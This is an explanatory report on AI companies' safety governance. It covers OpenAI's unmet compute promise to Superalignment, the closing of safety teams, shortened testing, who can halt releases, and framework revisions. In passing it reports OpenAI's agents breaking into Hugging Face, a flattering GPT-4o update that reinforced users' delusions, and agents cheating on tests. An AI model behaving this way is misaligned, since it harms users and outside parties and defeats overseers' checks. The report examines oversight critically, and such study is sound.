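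Such a steep fall would be expected in the simplified scheme if the favoured half at each step depended on the previous word. Replacing a quarter of the words at random would leave only about 56% of neighbouring pairs (0.75 × 0.75) intact and reduce detection of a 200-word text from about 69% to 23%. TextGrain may work differently from this scheme and from the tool that the Journal described, so the 99.9% from 2024 is not directly comparable with the new figures.

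The old objections remained. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and Rijo reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. The company released the watermark anyway, and made it the default only where the law applied. OpenAI could therefore have released the tool carefully despite the technical problems, but it lacked a strong enough reason to do so until the EU supplied one. Two more years of research may also have helped, since OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested.

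OpenAI has been more willing to mark images and audio than text. It began attaching signed metadata to images in 2024, and added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. It also opened a public verification tool. People can strip the metadata, and no detection method is foolproof. When the tool finds no mark, it gives no firm answer about where the image came from, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A similar rule for text would keep people from treating a missing watermark as proof of human authorship, but it would not protect a student whose own writing was wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

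At least one large rival was already moving towards watermarks while OpenAI held back. Google announced in May 2024, three months before the Journal's report, that SynthID could mark AI-generated text. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice and said that Claude models launched there from August 2, 2026 would embed watermarks in text (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic adds watermark to Claude generated content*, 2026). It applies its marks worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, though text from older models or heavily edited text may carry none. Anthropic acted only when the EU rules took effect, so its decision is not evidence that it would have done this voluntarily. But marking text worldwide suggests that a company can use watermarks outside Europe without expecting to lose too many customers.

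### Which reasons would justify leaving a tool unused

A company's reason for leaving a tool unused can explain the decision without justifying it. One test is whether the reason would still matter to a company that cared only about the people its product affects. Such a company would worry about false accusations and about employees reading private conversations. It would care about its daily user count only as a sign that people found the product useful, and it would want to know about a harm even if knowing might help someone sue. Having nobody responsible for the tool also fails the test, because it means nobody has weighed the tool's benefits against its drawbacks.

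Doubtful measurements and competition can each be a good or bad reason to leave a tool unused. A noisy result justifies waiting if staff have tried to get a better one, or if acting on a mistake would do more harm than waiting. A rival's behaviour justifies weaker safeguards only if the company can show that keeping the stronger ones would prevent little harm, and the company has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

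A sound objection to one use of a tool usually doesn't rule out other uses. Giving every teacher a watermark detector would have risked false accusations, but giving one to a few researchers, as OpenAI eventually did, carried much less of that risk. Similarly, privacy and false alarms were good reasons for OpenAI to hesitate before running classifiers for emotional dependence on all ChatGPT conversations, but not for leaving them out of its pre-release tests.

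## Compute, staff and time given to safety teams

To run a safety test before every launch, a company needs compute, people who can interpret the results, and enough time to act on them. Safety staff at OpenAI have complained about shortages of all three. Their best-documented complaint is about compute that the company had publicly promised.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The team would look for ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. This was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Leike told the magazine that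 the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI benefited from the announcement regardless of how much it later spent.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received close to that share. According to half a dozen anonymous sources, OpenAI gave each team a share of compute in a budget that it revised every quarter, and Superalignment's share was always far below the promised amount. Researchers with a new project could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI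 did not respond to Fortune.

The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

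The age of the chips could make the shortfall larger than the 2% figure suggests. If the sources were counting chips, and an old chip did a third as much work as a new one (a hypothetical ratio), 2% of the chips would supply only about 0.7% of the computing power.

Superalignment had about 25 members at the end, so the two publications may have interviewed some of the same people, and their reports can't be treated as fully independent. But when Leike resigned, he said under his own name that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Both reports say Murati was involved, and neither describes a quarter in which the team got what OpenAI had promised.

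Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

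The team may have been short of compute from the start, and the shortage may then have worsened. A shortage that began in November would look like a result of the failed coup, while an earlier one would suggest that OpenAI never budgeted for its promise. Murati's reported remark points to an earlier start, as does the sources' agreement that the team never got close to its 20%, since the team had already existed for four months by then.

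In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, it lacked the compute to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

### How much compute 20% would have been

OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

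The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount based on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year after that (an invented growth rate), it would have 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next three years. Under the 5% reading, the team would get 5 units every year. The table shows the team's share of the company's total compute under each reading.

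| What the promise meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The invented rate is close to outside estimates. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples each year and Anthropic's roughly quadruples. Newer chips generally do more work per dollar, so OpenAI's computing capacity has probably grown faster than its spending, and the true shares in later years would be smaller than those in the table.

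Under the 5% reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in the fourth year with about 0.2% of its compute. The company never promised to use a fifth of its processors for safety work for four years, though many people who read the announcement probably thought it had.

This also weakens the claim that the promise was unrealistic. Providing 20 of OpenAI's 100 units in the first year would have meant taking chips from many other projects. Providing 5 would have been much easier, and by the second or third year it would have had little effect on those projects.

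If the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is right, the team got less than half of the compute that even the 5% reading required in the first year. That share fits only the reading that left most of the compute until the end. Kahn's source said OpenAI never told the team that this was the plan. OpenAI closed the team ten months into the four-year period.

### The teams that OpenAI closed or moved

Superalignment was one of OpenAI's three safety teams in late 2023. The head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, had stepped down that July, and the company replaced his division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems dealt with publicly available models, and Preparedness with catastrophic risks. OpenAI has since closed, divided or moved all three, along with two later teams.

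OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person in all areas. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work went to the company's chief economist. Brundage did not specify where the rest of the staff would go. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and moved its members to other parts of the company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July 2026.

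| Team | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed in May 2024; its remaining staff of about 25 moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Closed in February 2026; its members moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Work divided among senior staff in other teams in July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| Safety Systems | Moved under the vice president of research in July 2026 |

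A company can close a safety team without cutting staff. OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment and Mission Alignment researchers, and nobody appears to have lost a job when it divided up the work of Preparedness, The Next Web noted. Some of those people may have continued the same research under another manager, but others may have moved to product work. A list of teams doesn't show which happened.

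The best headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In August, he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described the losses as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. If he was right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months. But he had already left by August, so he probably relied on former colleagues for the later number, and people could reasonably disagree about who belonged in either count.

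OpenAI's safety teams also lost several leaders. In 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team in 2023, to another research role, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, but about five months later he moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The heads of safety systems and of ethics left in the summer of 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

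Frequent turnover makes safety work harder, though some is normal in a fast-growing industry, and senior people in OpenAI's commercial departments left that summer too. An engineer who notices something odd in a model may not know who is now responsible for it, and a new head of safety needs time to learn which warnings to take seriously.

Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four top figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". These resignations don't show how many safety staff remain. The numbers above are all from OpenAI, so they can't show whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI employs more or fewer safety staff for its size.

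### Whether safety staff should work inside research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to her. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

The July reorganisation may have been less abrupt than it looked, because the two groups it combined may already have had the same boss. Safety already reported to Chen that spring, according to intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which attributes this to the technology publication The Information.

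Chen argued that the move would let safety staff influence a model from the start of its development, instead of inspecting it at the end. Several safety experts had made a similar case to The Information two years earlier, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research department. They said that keeping the team apart might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A separate department can also become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on.

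The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not been part of the release process. Researchers in the same department as the people training and releasing the model might have found it easier to get their tests included. They might also have got compute more easily, since they would be asking for part of their own department's budget.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported. Suppose a tester finds a serious problem a week before a launch. In a separate safety department, the tester's manager can take the problem to the chief executive without answering for the delay. If one executive is responsible for both safety and the training schedule, that executive may settle the matter before anyone higher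 up hears of it. The decision may be a good one, but people outside the department will have no chance to disagree.

A separate team is also easier to hold to account. When Preparedness was a single team with a named head, regulators and reporters knew whom to ask about a decision on catastrophic risk. OpenAI says its leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks now all report to Jain, which partly answers this objection.

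Putting safety staff inside research helps when they would otherwise learn of a problem too late or have nobody responsible for running their tool, while an independent safety team helps when research leaders know about a problem and want to launch anyway. A company could guard against both failures by having safety staff inside research run the tests and a small separate group review the results.

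OpenAI's record doesn't clearly favour either a separate safety team or one within research. Superalignment was a separate team led by a co-founder, but it still couldn't get the compute OpenAI had publicly promised it. In August 2026, after moving safety into research, OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Whether a safety team controls a budget and can stop a launch probably matters more than where it sits in the company.

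### How long the tests last

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The safety tests for GPT-4o, in May 2024, took about a week. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had nine days for the tests and worked extremely long hours.

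OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of its Preparedness team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and was not the best way to work. The company and its critics therefore agree on roughly how long the tests took, but not on whether that was enough.

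In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups were getting days to test new models, down from months in the past. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

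Automation can shorten some kinds of test without making the results worse. For example, 10,000 simulated conversations take half as long to run on twice as many processors. Companies can also reuse many of the tests they built for one model on the next. The six months spent testing GPT-4 are not a fair standard for every update, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step for OpenAI than most later releases and testers had fewer ready-made tools in 2023.

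Expert red teaming is harder to speed up. If a company wants 6,400 hours of it, 20 testers working 40 hours a week would need eight weeks. To finish in one week, the company would have to find 160 testers, and they would lose the chance to build on one another's discoveries. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests.

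Staff also need time after a test. If a result is bad, they have to work out whether it is real, change the model and test it again. A schedule with only enough days for the tests is long enough only if the model passes.

A company can start safety testing earlier by using an unfinished version of the model. OpenAI did this, according to the Financial Times, and said the versions it tested were almost the same as those it released. This is reasonable if the later changes are small. But small changes can combine to cause harm, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so an early test may miss a fault that appears only in the finished model.

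By 2026 OpenAI was releasing models even faster. In the July memo on the reorganisation, Chen wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter as a result, and that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). This is strong evidence because Chen was a senior executive writing to colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

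The release dates fit that description. Between January and November 2026, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, on average less than three months apart. Testing can take longer than the gap between releases, since staff can start testing one model before they release another. A team that gave each model the six months that GPT-4 had would always have been testing at least two models at once, and usually three.

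David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour people expect at a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

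Robinson was in a good position to judge, because anyone who compiles a safety report knows which results arrived late. However, his complaint was about the company's culture rather than a particular test that staff had skipped or cut short.

He also objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. The Express Tribune's headline (2026) quoted him as saying "Time for trial and error is over." The method has advantages, since millions of users will find faults that no test team could, and a company can quickly withdraw a bad personality update, as OpenAI did when it replaced its flattering GPT-4o within days. It is much less suitable for faults that do their damage at once, such as the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not undo.

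OpenAI can make more time for safety work when it considers a risk severe enough. During a two-week training pause in August 2026, it strengthened its research systems, had testers attack them, and tried out the new safeguards on smaller training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company told reporters that the pause was not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach alone, though the breach had made the work more urgent (Fortune, 2026).

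### Why figures for safety spending can't be compared

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced that August adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. This differs from the 20% promised in 2023 because it applies only to the monitored work. If that work used 30% of OpenAI's compute (an invented figure), the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total. Even so, OpenAI said that the changes had come at "great cost", and experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

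Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable to the 1% to 2% that Superalignment reportedly received, because the two measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | What it is a share of |
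|---|---|---|
| 20%, OpenAI, July 2023 | A promise to Superalignment, over four years | The compute OpenAI had secured by that date |
| 1–2%, OpenAI, 2023–24 | What Superalignment reportedly received | The company's compute |
| 6%, Anthropic, July 2026 | Safety work, in one week | Compute for AI research and development |
| About 20%, OpenAI, August 2026 | New monitoring | The cost of the work being monitored, to which it is added |

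Superalignment was one of several safety teams at OpenAI, so the company's total share of compute for safety must have been higher than the team's. Anthropic's figure covers safety work in general, but only as a share of research compute, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. If research used half of Anthropic's compute (again an invented figure), the 6% would be 3% of the total. A single week may also be unusual, since a company probably runs many more safety tests just before a launch than just after one.

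Deciding what counts as safety is even harder. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous and also a better product. A monitor that catches an agent cheating on its tests protects the public from a deceptive model and the company from paying for bad code. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. In August 2026 he said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. He did not explain in either statement how he separates safety work from other work.

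An invented company shows how much depends on that line. It has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 to serve customers and 400 for research and development. The 400 units include:

- 8 units for research on controlling future models;
- 12 for safety tests before release;
- 20 for monitoring models during training;
- 40 for training models to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests.

A critic could count only research on future models, divide it by all the company's compute, and report that safety gets 0.8%. The company could count all four items, divide them by its research compute, and report 20%. Both calculations are correct. A company could also make itself look better by switching from the first definition to the second, without adding any compute.

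Work that serves both safety and capabilities also complicates policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the model, if extra compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but if it comes from capability research, they arrive later and safety researchers have more time to prepare for them.

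In the model's baseline case, customers give up compute, and more of it goes to safety early on. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results are not forecasts. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before it knows how useful the research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. On that analysis, a promise like OpenAI's is sensible if the compute goes to work that mainly improves safety, and riskier if the company can count work that also makes its models more powerful.

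More consistent reporting would solve part of the problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to the internal data behind such figures. Evaluators with that access could check that a company's definition of safety work stays the same from one report to the next. To compare two companies, they would also need both companies to use the same definition and publish amounts of compute as well as percentages.

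## Who has the authority to stop a release

A safety team with enough compute, staff and time can find a serious fault before a launch, but it usually can't stop the launch. At the companies that describe their process in most detail, safety staff test the model and make a recommendation, and executives decide what to do about it.

### The decision at OpenAI

OpenAI gives the fullest description of its process in its Preparedness Framework. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold, or asks for more evidence. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. The group can then recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

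At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, which the company says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The executives who receive this advice also appoint the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But the company promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An executive who overruled the group would leave evidence that colleagues could find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, to end its leaders'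 power to override the group.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the executives' decision. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later at the US government's AI testing centre, joined the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will attend meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer.

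The directors' duties changed in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. In return, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, and not profit, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important of 20 concessions.

The committee is therefore further from commercial pressure than the chief executive. It has the right to demand reports from the company's leaders, but the framework does not require anyone to notify it when those leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A committee that meets occasionally could easily learn of a disagreement only after the launch.

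### Other companies

Anthropic gives a central role to its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Under the May 2025 version of that policy, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision together, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects some directors. The July 2026 version is built around regular risk reports and sets rules for when outside reviewers must examine them.

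At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google (2026). A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes Google executives and board members from its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, called that section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to establish clear authority over decisions and appoint an executive risk officer.

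Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In an earlier framework, from 2025, Meta left release decisions to unnamed senior leaders. xAI said in its 2025 framework that it intended to make specific people responsible for specific risks.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
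| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, which can reverse it, and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Safety and research teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Internal reviewers | Launch Review forum | Council of Google executives and Alphabet directors, with no stated power to reverse a launch |
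| Meta (2025 framework) | Internal and outside researchers | Unnamed senior leaders | Not specified |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Staff responsible for each risk | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's process is the easiest to criticise, partly because the company has published so much about it. A company that doesn't say who decides whether to stop a release may have a better or worse process.

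### Advice, vetoes and fixed rules

An adviser can recommend a delay, but the person in charge may go ahead anyway. Someone with a veto can stop a launch even if everyone else wants to go ahead. A rule set in advance requires the company to stop the launch if the model fails a stated condition, regardless of what anyone thinks at the time.

Suppose a company plans to release a new chatbot on Tuesday. On the Friday before, testers find that it reinforces a user's delusions in 40 of 1,000 simulated conversations, while the current version does so in 15. The testers want two weeks to find the cause. A rival is about to launch a similar product, and the sales team has already promised customers the new chatbot.

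If the testers can only advise, the head of safety takes their request to the chief executive, who may well agree. But the chief executive could also decide to release the chatbot on Tuesday, reasoning that 4% is a small number, that simulated users aren't real ones, and that engineers can fix the problem later.

If the head of safety has a veto, the company can't launch a model until they are satisfied. The chief executive would have to persuade or replace them, and replacing them would be slow and conspicuous. But the head of safety may block good models out of excessive caution. They may also hesitate to use the veto for anything short of a disaster, because they lose goodwill each time they use it.

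Now suppose the company had decided months earlier not to release any chatbot whose rate of this behavior in tests was more than one percentage point above the current chatbot's. The gap is 2.5 points, so the launch stops without anyone having to argue for stopping it. Such a rule is the best protection against commercial pressure, but it covers only what the company thought to measure. If testers had only felt that the chatbot was too eager to please, as some did before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the rule would not have stopped the launch, but a head of safety with a veto could have.

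A fixed rule can also give the wrong result. If both versions truly reinforced delusions 1.5% of the time, the new one would still fail this test about 3% of the time by chance. A chatbot as bad as the one in the example would pass about 2% of the time. If staff could run the test five times and keep the best result, that chatbot would pass about 11% of the time, so the company also has to set the number of attempts in advance.

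*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the framework's first version, proposed that four groups should all have to approve any potentially risky release, and that each should have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. Staff could still disagree about lesser matters without blocking anything. The essay contrasts this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had advised against the launch but had no power to prevent it.

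### What happened when a fixed rule applied

The consequences of crossing a capability threshold often depend on judgement, even though many sentences in companies' frameworks look like fixed rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, examines the thresholds that call for new protections. When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company's own advisers and executives decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a condition so flexible that the rule is not very different from advice.

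OpenAI's rule for the Critical threshold looks stricter. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

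This was a reasonable reading of the rule, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and it introduced stronger controls immediately. The rule also stopped some of the work. But in April 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became this capable. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to work out the standard while approval of its most advanced model was pending, and a rule fixed in advance is meant to avoid that pressure. It released the model on September 3 as its first at the Critical level.

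OpenAI has since suggested a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Under such a rule, the burden of proof would fall on staff who wanted to continue a run, not on those who doubted it was safe. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and its guidelines are not yet binding.

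### Models and updates that escape review

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but it applies to smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

Some exemption is sensible, because a company that changes its products every few weeks can't run months of biological tests each time. But staff may not know an update is unexpectedly capable until they have tested it. Someone has to decide, before seeing the results, how much testing an update needs, and a team in a hurry has a reason to call its update minor.

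The type of harm also matters. The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Flattery that worsens one person's delusions would not count under either definition, even if it happened to many people separately.

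The April 2025 update to GPT-4o therefore probably fell outside the formal process. The framework did not require the Safety Advisory Group to review it, or anyone to tell the board's committee about the testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but neither framework specifies who would make that decision or who could appeal against it.

The first version of OpenAI's framework covered a related risk, persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 the company removed this category because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies, its Model Spec and investigations of misuse.

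Models can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has started to do this with the alignment evaluations it introduced for Astra.

### Who can change the rules

A company can usually rewrite its own rules. Fortune noted that OpenAI had once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said it had not used in practice. Safeguards must now reduce the risk sufficiently, but no longer to a named level.

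The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide, as they do for a launch. The people who must obey the framework can therefore relax it. The OpenAI governance framework has a different procedure, in which safety leaders, executives and several other officers can propose changes and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but does not seem to ask for its approval.

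Other companies also revise their rules often. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) warns readers to "expect significant changes" as the company's models improve.

Revising rules often can be reasonable. Nobody could have written good rules for Astra in 2023, and OpenAI made its monitoring rules much stricter after the breach of Hugging Face. Revision becomes a problem when a company loosens a rule shortly before it would have blocked a release. A company could guard against this by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only after its next major release.

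A chief executive has to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of rivals, so even an honest one may slightly overrate the case for launching a model. Removing the chief executive from the decision has drawbacks too, because someone has to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, and a safety officer who gets no credit for a useful product may undervalue it. OpenAI's arrangement, with a board committee that must ignore profit, is a reasonable solution in principle if the committee gets full information in time.

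### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most disputed change to a framework came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The commitment had been a fixed rule since Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and it applied regardless of what other companies did.

The promise had already become less strict in practice, which gave executives some room to continue with temporary measures. In the policy's May 2025 version, Anthropic said that if a model needed the third level of protections and the company could not provide them immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

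Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old commitment with a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and careful developers could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to achieve the old policy's strongest protections without government help.

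Critics replied that a promise means little if a company drops it when it becomes expensive. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, told Time magazine that the change showed society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. According to The Next Web, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment.

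Anthropic's argument has some force. If its executives would not have paused, an honest policy is better than a false one, and regular risk reports give outsiders more to examine than a promise about the future. But under the old rule, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite the rule and say that the company had to stop. Under the new policy, that employee has to persuade executives that stopping is worthwhile even though competitors are probably not stopping. Anthropic may also have underestimated how much a pause by one leading company could influence governments and rivals, though nobody has tested this.

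### What the law requires

Companies' frameworks were voluntary at first, but Williams and Freund say the frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The EU imposes the most detailed duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

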